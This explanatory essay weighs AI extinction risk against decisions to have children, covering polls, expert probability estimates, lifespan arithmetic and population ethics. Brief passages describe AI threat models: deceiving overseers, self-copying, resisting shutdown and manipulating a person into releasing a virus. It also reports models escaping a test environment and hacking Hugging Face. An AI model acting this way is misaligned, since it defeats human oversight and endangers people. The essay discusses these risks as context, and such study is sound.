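# AI risk, the decision to have children, and the choice between AI and climate change as a priority

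## Who is changing life plans because of AI, and what do they fear?

Some people have decided against having a child, or a second one, because they expect advanced AI to kill or displace humanity within a few decades. Others with the same expectation wonder whether it still makes sense to save for a pension, start a long degree or buy a house. The worry started among people who build or study AI, and reached a much larger public in September 2026. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report, describes mothers who now ask whether their children will live to grow up.

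An *AI catastrophe* is an event in which advanced AI kills most or all people, or permanently takes the future out of human control. An *existential risk* is a risk, from any cause, of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Transformative AI* is AI able to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for better or worse. A person's *AI timeline* is their estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, usually given as probabilities by date, such as 30% by 2040. People with "short timelines" expect it soon.

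*P(doom)* is an informal term for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The estimate means little without a date and a definition of doom, and people often leave out both. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* used "doom" for several kinds of disaster, while Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* used p(doom) only for catastrophes severe enough to threaten human survival.

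### How AI might cause a catastrophe

People could use AI to kill. Designing a biological weapon takes rare skills, and an AI system that provided those skills would enable more people to design one. The same is true of cyberattacks on power or water supplies.

A different worry is that people could lose control of AI without anyone intending harm. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that*, Broad and Metz describe how this might happen: companies give AI systems more autonomy and connect them to the internet, then eventually to power grids, stock markets and weapons. The system need not be conscious or hostile. Tom's Guide gives the example of a very capable system with a broad environmental goal, whose makers failed to specify everything else that people value. The system would be dangerous because it would pursue that goal so effectively. It might deceive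 its overseers, copy itself or resist a shutdown, since a shutdown would keep it from finishing.

AI companies already use AI to help with AI research. If that process ran faster than people could follow, a scenario researchers call recursive self-improvement, it could produce *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Many developers expect *alignment*, the work of building human values into AI systems, to contain the danger. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, do not think present techniques can guarantee safety, according to a CNN report carried in translation by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg.

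The vaguest part of the fear that AI will kill everyone is how it would do so. Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?* ("Will AI really kill us all?") presents both sides of the question. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, can easily imagine a smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a self-improving AI might not need human help and could synthesise organisms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares the task to building a Lego model without instructions, and says the pieces won't assemble themselves if you tip them on the floor. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the form of the claim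 because a scientific claim must be refutable.

Broad and Metz also quote Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who thinks an AI that escapes a laboratory and kills millions is very far away and worries more about an escaped virus. Escape alone is less remote, since in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's experimental models left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, with no human direction. But Xing's objection concerns the large gap between breaking into a company's servers and killing people.

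### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in the second week of September, when the Hugging Face attack had already unsettled people. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express the same fear in private.

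Coxon's resignation post spread because colleagues who were staying agreed with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. In the reply, which Axios reprinted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team lead there, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. The post had more than 110 million views at Axios' first count and 164.8 million at Tom's Guide's later count.

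Many readers took Hubinger's reply for a blunder, or for marketing, weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Marketing is an unlikely motive for Coxon, who was leaving the industry. It also doesn't explain why prominent researchers had been giving similar or higher figures for years. The difference this time was the audience. Axios noted that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A parent, however, hears a one-in-ten chance that their child will die. Axios also conceded that outsiders cannot check such warnings. That makes the numbers a poor basis for deciding whether to have a baby, though there may be no better ones available.

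### Four different fears

"I'm afraid of what AI will do to my child" can mean at least four things, and they lead to different decisions.

Hubinger's number provoked the fear of *early death*, that the child will die at five or fifteen along with everyone else. A prospective parent with this fear needs to know how likely the catastrophe is before the child reaches a given age, and whether a short life can be good. This fear also unsettles other plans, because the parents' own old age is just as uncertain.

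One fear is *a life worse than death*, in which people survive and wish they had not. Readers of an essay on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for many years, complained that its author had considered only utopia and extinction. They wrote that an AI might keep people alive for its own purposes, in misery or drugged contentment. Anyone who takes this seriously has a reason not to have a child. Even a small probability may be enough, because the outcome is so bad that a happy childhood would not obviously make up for it.

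Another fear is *a world without paid work*. The person who asked *Would you have a baby in 2024?* on the same forum was struck by a remark from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, who wondered whether the last child who would ever be able to get intellectual work had been born in 2016, or perhaps 2020. This is by far the most widespread fear. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, found that 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over ten years, as did 69% of those under 30. An earlier wave of the survey found that 44% of people aged 30 to 49 worried about losing their own job or hours to AI. But a person without a job can still have a good life if somebody pays for it, so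 this fear affects how much to save and what to study more than whether to have a child.

*Guilt* at having a child during a crisis concerns the parent's conduct more than the child's welfare, so a parent can feel it while believing that the child is happy. CNN's report quotes a parent online who doubts reality, sees no point in things and feels guilty for having brought a child into this world. Some people without children expect to feel this guilt and plan around it. One reader of the LessWrong essay did not want to stand helpless beside a baby, with less time to act on the danger, and hopes to become a parent once AI has made the world safe.

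### People who say they changed their plans

Krueger says he has no children partly because of what he thinks will happen if people lose control of AI. He gives no other details. He has worried about the risk for more than fifteen years and initiated the one-sentence public statement on extinction risk that leading researchers and executives signed in 2023. Last year he founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against building more powerful systems.

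Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, has said he stopped at one child partly because he came to expect advanced AI sooner. He had given it a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, raised that to more than 70%, and then moved the date closer still. He also thought the decision depends a lot on whether a person works on reducing AI risk and whether a child would get in the way of that work, and he thought it would in his case.

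The fullest account is Nikola Jurkovic's LessWrong essay *Mourning a life without AI*. He begins by saying that he expects never to replace his only pair of winter boots. He argues that buying property, getting a long education and paying into a pension make much less sense if superintelligence arrives within ten years, because these choices assume the familiar world will last at least another decade. He had hoped to raise a family and now thinks he probably will not.

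Jurkovic thinks it more likely than not that everyone will be dead within twenty years, but he also sees some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years, which makes his *expected* lifespan enormous. In either case, he does not expect to have the family life he had in mind, in a world like the present one. He would also reject a simulated version, because if simulated children could feel, he would think it a crime to make them live in a world worse than the utopia outside.

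A commenter on *Mourning a life without AI* told Jurkovic he should say that he does not *want* to raise a family because of AI, since he very probably could. She argued that parents have always raised children for a world unlike their own, and later put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at about 1%. They disagreed mostly about forecasts, but also about what counts as having a family. Jurkovic meant raising a child from birth to eighteen, which he probably could not do if his forecast was right.

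These three are unusual among prospective parents. Krueger and Kokotajlo work on AI risk professionally, and Jurkovic was writing for a forum where many people share his premises. The mothers in CNN's report are more like the general public, but they already have children, and CNN does not report that any of them has decided against having another.

Molly Kinder, a mother of three in Washington, had left the Brookings Institution to found an organisation on AI and jobs, so she already worked on the threat to paid work every day. One September morning, a block from where she had hugged her four-year-old goodbye, she saw the extinction warnings on her phone. She said she reacted as a mother, and she cleared her schedule to write about it. A therapist from North Carolina travelled to Washington with Pause AI US, a group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems. She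 held up a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter in congressional offices and was in tears by the end of every meeting. Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia, had hesitated over climate change before having her son three and a half years ago. She wasn't thinking about extinction from AI then, but it is now a constant background worry, and she has resolved to concentrate on her son.

Alarm about AI has changed the moods and politics of people who are already parents, though not all of them. Julie Scelfo, founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, prefers to work on harms already happening to children, such as damage to their education and mental health.

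Many people who accept the arguments about AI risk have still had children, or have changed nothing. One woman wrote in reply to *Would you have a baby in 2024* that she was due in January with her second child. Before her first, she had assumed that a baby would not be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, she felt that it would have been worth it even if the world had ended the next day. A university teacher who rates the danger as high reported living exactly as before in *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, and found it mildly reassuring that the family owns four houses in a Swedish forest.

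### What the polls measure

CNN also reported that by early September, 64% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become powerful enough to pose a serious threat to humanity's survival. Vesti.bg's translation of the report omits the pollster, sample size and exact question, and no published poll matches the figure. The article also cites a new CNN poll, but for voters' views on regulation.

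Two polls resemble the one CNN cited, but neither fits its description. Public First, a London firm, questioned 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reported the total, 63%, but the poll was too late for CNN's "early September" and used a different question. An online poll of October 2025, reported in Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, matches CNN's 64% and its scale, "somewhat or very likely", but the 64% was for the statement that AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can. Until its source is found, CNN's figure deserves little weight on its own.

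Its general size is plausible, since other polls with loosely worded questions get similar results. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) shows that a majority already thought AI could threaten civilisation more than three years before Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were *concerned* about a threat to human survival. The share is much lower when the question is whether extinction is likely. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters polled by The Argument in late May and early June 2026 said it was, while only 6% of the sample named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters expected human extinction from AI but cared more about other things, which suggests that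 telling a pollster "yes" is weak evidence that someone has changed their life. Even after the September alarm, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans favoured slowing AI development but not stopping it.

No pollster appears to have asked whether AI has affected anyone's decision to have a child, although researchers have asked the same about climate change. The available evidence is testimony, most of it from a small and unusual group of people who think about AI risk for a living or as a serious hobby. Their accounts establish that some people have acted on the fear and explain why, but cannot show whether it has affected birth rates. Birth statistics cannot show this yet either, because a couple who gave up trying for a baby in September 2026 would not show up in them before the summer of 2027.

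## How likely is an AI catastrophe within a child's lifetime?

A child born in 2027 will turn ten in 2037 and could turn eighty in 2107. Parents weighing the danger need a probability for each part of that span. Most available estimates cover only the next ten years or have no end date.

### Estimates from individuals

Hubinger gave his figure, more than 10% within ten years, as a personal view and not as Anthropic's. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he considers the risk from today's models low. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but the summary above the article changes the period to "this decade", which leaves about four years and more than doubles the implied risk per year.

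Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Lists of p(doom) figures often include both Hinton and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who estimated 10 to 25%. But Amodei gave no date, and his estimate was for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Bengio's 20%, from 2023, also had no date and was for AI that "turns out catastrophic".

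Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* includes views from both extremes. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts p(doom) at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs and a long-standing critic of these fears, gives no number. He thinks any estimate is a wild guess and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". There is no agreed probability of nuclear war, so his comparison is hard to convert into a percentage.

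Employees of the AI companies give some of the highest figures. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of the three companies, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("There is a chance of human extinction, says a former researcher at the big AI labs"). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree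 to an interview.

Some of these people are estimating different events. Soares told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means "the last human drawing the last breath". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. People could lose control of the future and still live to old age. All of these outcomes are AI catastrophes, but for a parent who fears a child's early death, Christiano's warning and Hubinger's do not confirm each other.

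### Surveys and forecasting panels

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The latest survey dates from December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It is not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid") gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading venues, received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580. The survey asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, without specifying a time frame. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. About half the respondents gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

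The forecast closest to what a parent needs comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked a panel of AI experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers for two scenarios. In one, AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. In the other, progress by 2030 is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

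| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would mean about 830 million deaths, but most children would survive it. An earlier tournament by the same institute produced an estimate of about 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

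That headline, however, is about a different study with a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have a catastrophic outcome by 2030, where "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Estimates depend heavily on the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, but only a 1 to 5% chance of one killing a tenth of humanity by then.

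Estimates of 10% are common, but they refer to different outcomes and periods. Hubinger and Hinton give a 10% chance that everyone dies within ten years, or about 1% a year. The forecasting panel gives a 10% chance of a smaller disaster over about 75 years if AI advances rapidly, or about 0.14% a year. The surveyed researchers' 10% cannot be converted to a yearly rate. Kauk (2026) got the same figure in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* by putting the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He does not treat their answers as independent judgements, since the models were probably trained on the published polls.

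### When transformative AI might arrive

Predicting that transformative AI will arrive soon is different from predicting that we will probably die soon, although people who are frightened by the first prediction often hear the second. If a catastrophe requires transformative AI, its probability by a given date is the probability that such AI arrives early enough to cause it by then, multiplied by the probability that it does so. Someone who thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, and a 20% chance of promptly causing a catastrophe if it arrives, should put the chance of a catastrophe by 2042 at 10%.

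AI Impacts respondents put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In 2016 the date was 2061. But when AI Impacts asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, and the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. The dates also depend on the analysis, because respondents supply a few pairs of years and probabilities, and the analyst has to choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

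Company leaders tend to give earlier dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction of systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' forecasts mostly fell far short of such claims. Forecasts for narrower abilities are closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 2028.

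Researchers disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. In October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 of them, defining AGI as AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about AI's greatest risk"), 22.3% thought it already existed. The poll is small, but it shows that a predicted arrival date is of little use to a parent without a definition of AGI.

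### Why the numbers diverge, and how far to trust them

There is no *base rate* for an AI catastrophe, meaning a frequency with which it has happened in similar cases. Insurers can estimate the chance that a house burns down from records of past fires, but nobody has a record of worlds that built superintelligence. Hinton, whose 10% estimate carries as much authority as anyone's, told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

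A track record cannot show whether these forecasts are reliable either. Human survival to 2036 would not prove Hubinger wrong, because he thought it the more likely outcome. Khlaaf's complaint that the claim is unfalsifiable therefore applies even to an estimate with a date. Forecasters can build a record on nearer-term questions, such as software benchmarks, but skill at those may not carry over to predicting human extinction.

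Experts also disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues found that this disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. The disagreement would remain even if every expert became perfectly confident.

Estimates of AI risk depend greatly on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the speakers began, the median answer was in the 40 to 60% range, while the median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had answered 5% to a similar question. Some of the difference may come from slightly different wording and two years of AI progress, but people who worry about extinction are also more likely to attend such an event.

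The AI Impacts surveys may have a milder form of the same problem. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, pointed out that only 15% of those invited to the 2023 round had replied, and suspected that unconcerned researchers had been more likely to ignore the invitation. The response rate for the latest round was 10%. Grace, who leads the surveys, thinks they are more robust than critics believe and wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* in reply. The surveys are also biased in the other direction, because frontier companies publish less than they used to, so the survey probably reaches too few of their staff. The Palisade interviews suggest that some of those people would have raised the average.

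The wording of the questions also affects the answers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, in their peer-reviewed report of the 2023 survey, found that the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how they asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing, in which the questioner introduces extinction and the respondent supplies a number. When a separate study, which Portfolio also describes, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Both results can be true, since a person may think a disaster 10% likely and still worry more about something that is already happening.

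The estimates show that many well-informed people do not consider the risk negligible, but a parent cannot use these estimates to determine whether it is closer to 1% or 30%.

### Should such weak estimates affect a life plan?

People who discuss AI risk online often argue that estimates of catastrophe should have little or no effect on the decision to have children. They reason that long-range predictions about technology have a poor record, and predictions of the end of the world have a worse one, so a sensible person should reduce a 10% estimate to perhaps 2%. That is of the same order as the lifetime risk of dying on the road, which parents respond to by using a car seat and otherwise carrying on as normal.

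An uncertain estimate could be too low as well as too high. Suppose the estimate is 10%, and the true figure is equally likely to be three times lower or three times higher. The average of 3.3% and 30% is nearly 17%, so the uncertainty raises the probability to use in the decision. Lowering the estimate would require a reason to think that the people making it err on the high side.

The Harvard audience is one such reason. The long line of failed predictions of apocalypse is another, though it is weaker than it looks because nobody would be around to record a correct one. Other evidence suggests that experts have been too complacent. Between 2016 and 2024, researchers' expected date for machines that outdo people at everything moved nineteen years closer, so in 2016 they had apparently underestimated how fast the field would move. Hinton admits that nobody knows how to estimate the risk and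 concludes that people should be cautious, which is more defensible than treating ignorance as reassurance.

The forum argument is right, at least, that a decision that depends on whether the risk is 8% or 12% has no sound basis, because no one can estimate the risk that precisely. A parent would do better to ask whether their decision would change at any point between 1% and 30%.

### What a yearly risk does to a lifespan

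The *hazard rate* is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not already happened. A figure such as "10% in ten years" is only part of the forecast because it does not give the hazard rate for each year.

Suppose a child would otherwise live exactly 80 years, but there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the child's first decade. If that risk is spread evenly over the ten years and there is none afterwards, a child who dies in the catastrophe dies at five on average. The child's expected lifespan is therefore 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 5 = 72.5 years.

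A 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.05% a year, since 0.9895¹⁰ is about 0.90. If that risk continues after the first decade and lasts for all eight, the chance of reaching 80 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Adding up the chances of being alive at every moment from birth to 80 gives an expected lifespan of about 54 years. The first decade's risk reduces the expected lifespan by 7.5 years, and the risk in the other seven decades reduces it by a further 18.

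| Risk that AI kills everyone | Chance of reaching 18 | Chance of reaching 80 | Expected lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in the first decade, then none | 90% | 90% | 72.5 years |
| 10% in the first decade, halving every decade | 86% | 81% | 68 years |
| 10% in every decade | 83% | 43% | 54 years |
| 50% in the first decade, then none | 50% | 50% | 42 years |

Two people can therefore agree with Hubinger about the next ten years and disagree by 18 years about a child's expected lifespan. One may see superintelligence as a single dangerous transition, after which an AI on people's side protects those who survive. The other may expect new danger from every generation of systems and from every new company or government that builds one. Hubinger's figure doesn't show which of them is right, and interviewers rarely ask about this.

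The forecasting panel's figures imply a much lower risk. If AI progress is rapid, the risk is roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. This would reduce an 80-year life expectancy by about five years for a child born in 2027, or by about one year if progress is slow. Both estimates overstate the loss, because they assume that the child dies in any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

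The same arithmetic shows how much the expected loss depends on shrinking the risk estimate. If all the risk falls in the first decade, each percentage point reduces a child's life expectancy by about nine months. A 2% risk reduces it by a year and a half, which few parents would notice in a forecast of their child's health, while a 30% risk reduces it by more than 22 years.

### Compared with childhood in 1800

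Parents once faced losses on the scale of the most pessimistic row in the table. According to Neuzil (2025), in *Don't let a rough world discourage you from having kids*, 46% of American children in 1800 died before the age of five, compared with 0.7% today. The source is an opinion article in favour of having children, and the country had no national register of deaths in 1800, so the 46% figure must be a reconstruction. The exact percentage is less reliable than the general size of the change.

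By that standard, a 10% risk over a child's first decade would be many times today's risk of death in early childhood, but less than a quarter of the risk in 1800. Neuzil argues that anyone who thinks today's world is too dangerous for children must also think that nobody before modern times should have had a family. But couples in 1800 had no reliable contraception, so their having children is poor evidence that they thought the odds acceptable.

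Unlike past child mortality, extinction would also kill whole families. At 1800 rates, a couple with six children could expect about three to reach the age of five, and the survivors grew up in a society that continued. In an extinction, the parents would die too, so they would not be left to grieve, but having more children would not improve the chance that any survived.

### The case for expecting a longer life

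The calculations so far count only the risk that AI will kill people. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work made existential risk a subject of academic study, also considers the possible benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette and compares it instead to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die during the operation but will soon die without it.

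In his simplest model, people alive today would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which would give them roughly 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%.

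The break-even risk depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the 40, it would be 33%. For a newborn with 80 years ahead and the same 20-year gain, it would be 20%, because a healthy child has more years to lose than the average adult. Bostrom accepts that the old and the ill have reason to want superintelligence sooner, and that the young can wait.

How people value distant years matters almost as much. If each year of life counts 3% less than the year before, centuries of extra life add very little value, and the break-even risk in the simple model falls from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When he adds this risk aversion to the model, the best launch date moves later.

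He uses fuller models to work out when to launch, assuming that safety research steadily lowers the risk. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. He often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, because researchers should learn fastest once they have the actual system to test. If safety work makes little progress during the pause, there is much less reason to pause.

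Bostrom also counts only the interests of people who already exist, so he gives no weight to future generations or to a child a couple is still considering. He treats failure as a quick death, which leaves out the possibility of a life worse than death.

A couple does not choose when superintelligence arrives, but they can learn from Bostrom how large the gain could be, and that gain dominates the calculation. A 1% chance that their child lives 1,400 years instead of 80 adds about 13 years to the child's expected lifespan, more than a 10% risk of extinction in the first decade takes away. But the 1% is a guess with no more evidence behind it than the 10%, so someone who dismisses the danger as guesswork has to dismiss the 1,400 years as well. For a parent who wants to know whether a child will grow up, the chance of reaching 18 is a better guide than an average that includes a small chance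 of living 1,400 years.

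## Is it unfair to a child to be born if the world may end early?

A prospective parent can believe their child has a one-in-ten chance of dying young and still not know whether having the child would be wrong. Many people feel it would be unfair to the child, but it is harder to explain how the child would be worse off than if never born.

### A short life compared with none

Julia Wise, a mother who thinks AI may transform or end the world her children grow up in, argues in *Raising children on the eve of AI* that a reasonably happy life cut short is better than never being born. In the 1980s, a friend's parents asked their priest whether the threat of nuclear war made it wrong to have a baby, and he told them it was all right. Wise takes the worry to be that nobody should create a person who will never reach their potential, but she finds this unintuitive. She thinks most children enjoy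 life by the age of one or so, and that another five, ten or twenty years would be well worth having. Her older children told her they are glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

The evidence on children's happiness is limited, as Wise admits, partly because nobody knows how much a child's answers mean. She relies on the finding that happiness over a lifetime follows a U-shaped curve, which puts children at one of its high ends. A commenter objected that in other analyses happiness simply falls with age. That would still make the young the happiest, so the objection does little to weaken her argument.

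Wise's assumption that the worst case is death matters more. She says she has not properly thought through dystopia or torture, finds them very difficult to think about, and advises anyone who is undecided to consider them more. Another commenter agreed that a reasonably happy short life is better than none, but doubted it was safe to assume the life would be happy. He wondered what survivors of the atomic bombs would think of C. S. Lewis's advice, which Wise quotes, to go on doing "sensible and human things" under the threat.

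### Why it is hard to say that the child is harmed

An act normally harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit saw that this test fails when the act also brings the person into existence. Suppose a couple conceive a child in 2027, and the child dies at ten in an AI catastrophe. If they had waited until the danger had passed, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. Waiting could not have given the child conceived in 2027 a safer childhood, because that child would never have existed.

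This is the *non-identity problem*. Corey Katz describes it as a tension between two claims. For example, if a person is born with incurable blindness but still has a life worth living, whoever chose to create them seems to have wronged them, yet with any other choice that person would never have existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, Parfit's analysis of the problem is central for theories on which a wrong must be bad for somebody in particular.

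The problem does not excuse whoever causes the catastrophe. Vance's *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* quotes the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's example of someone who hides a bomb in a kindergarten on a seven-year timer. The children it will kill have not been born yet, but the bomber clearly wrongs them, because without the bomb they would still have existed and would have lived longer. A company that built a lethal AI system would be in the bomber's position towards children born after the work began. Their parents would not be, because the children would never have existed without their parents' decision to have them.

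Parents may still do wrong without making the child worse off. Vance cites Elizabeth Harman's case of a woman who becomes pregnant by rape and loves the child so much that she would not wish the past undone. Her preference does not make the rape permissible. Rivka Weinberg, a philosopher at Scripps College whose book *The Risk of a Lifetime* covers the ethics of having children, rejects the idea that existence is a favour parents can set against the harms. She argues that existence is only the condition for being benefited or harmed at all. Jensen's review of the book, also titled *The Risk of a Lifetime*, adds Weinberg's observation that the problem does not arise in many moral theories. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare, for instance, can prefer a later, safer child to an earlier, endangered one without having to identify a victim. That bears more on when to have a child than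 on whether to have one. The reviewer for Public Discourse (2016) admired Weinberg's treatment of the problem but suspected a "rhetorical sleight of hand".

A child who has ten good years and then dies has lost a future, but it isn't obvious that the parents are to blame for that. If a child's life is so bad that it would have been better not to live it, however, the parents can't defend having the child by appealing to the non-identity problem, the point that the child would otherwise never have existed.

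### Does a good life count in favour of creating it?

Wise's argument would be stronger if a child's likely happiness were a reason to have the child. Many philosophers deny that it is. Jan Narveson argued in the 1960s that we have a duty to make people happy but no duty to create people because they would be happy. The *procreation asymmetry* is the view that expected misery is a reason against creating a person, while expected happiness is no reason in favour. Jeff McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, treats this asymmetry as the common-sense view.

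The asymmetry looks alarming for a couple worried about AI. Suppose they think their child has a 99% chance of a good life, long or short, and a 1% chance of a miserable one. If only the chance of misery counts in the decision, they should not have the child. By the same reasoning, nobody else should have a child either, because every child has some chance of misery. Several philosophers have thought that the asymmetry leads to *anti-natalism*, the view that having children is wrong.

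Andreas Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, argues that they misunderstand what it means for a happy life to be neutral. It must mean that the worlds with and without the extra person cannot be ranked, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. If they were equally good, a world where Ben has a welfare of 5 and a world where he has a welfare of 6 would each be exactly as good as a world without him, and therefore as good as each other. But the second is better, because Ben is better off and nobody else is worse off.

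In this sense of "neutral", something bad combined with something neutral is not necessarily bad overall. The numbers below represent each person's lifetime welfare, and a dash means that the person never exists.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is added | 5 | – | – |
| Two modest lives are added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A bad life and a good life are added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Adding Ben with a bad life and Cleo with a good one is better than adding both with modest lives, because the same people exist either way and Cleo gains more than Ben loses. Adding the two modest lives is neutral, so adding nobody is not better than that. Adding nobody is therefore not better than adding the bad life and the good one, because if it were, it would also be better than adding the two modest lives. The good life offsets the badness of the bad one, even though it counts for nothing by itself.

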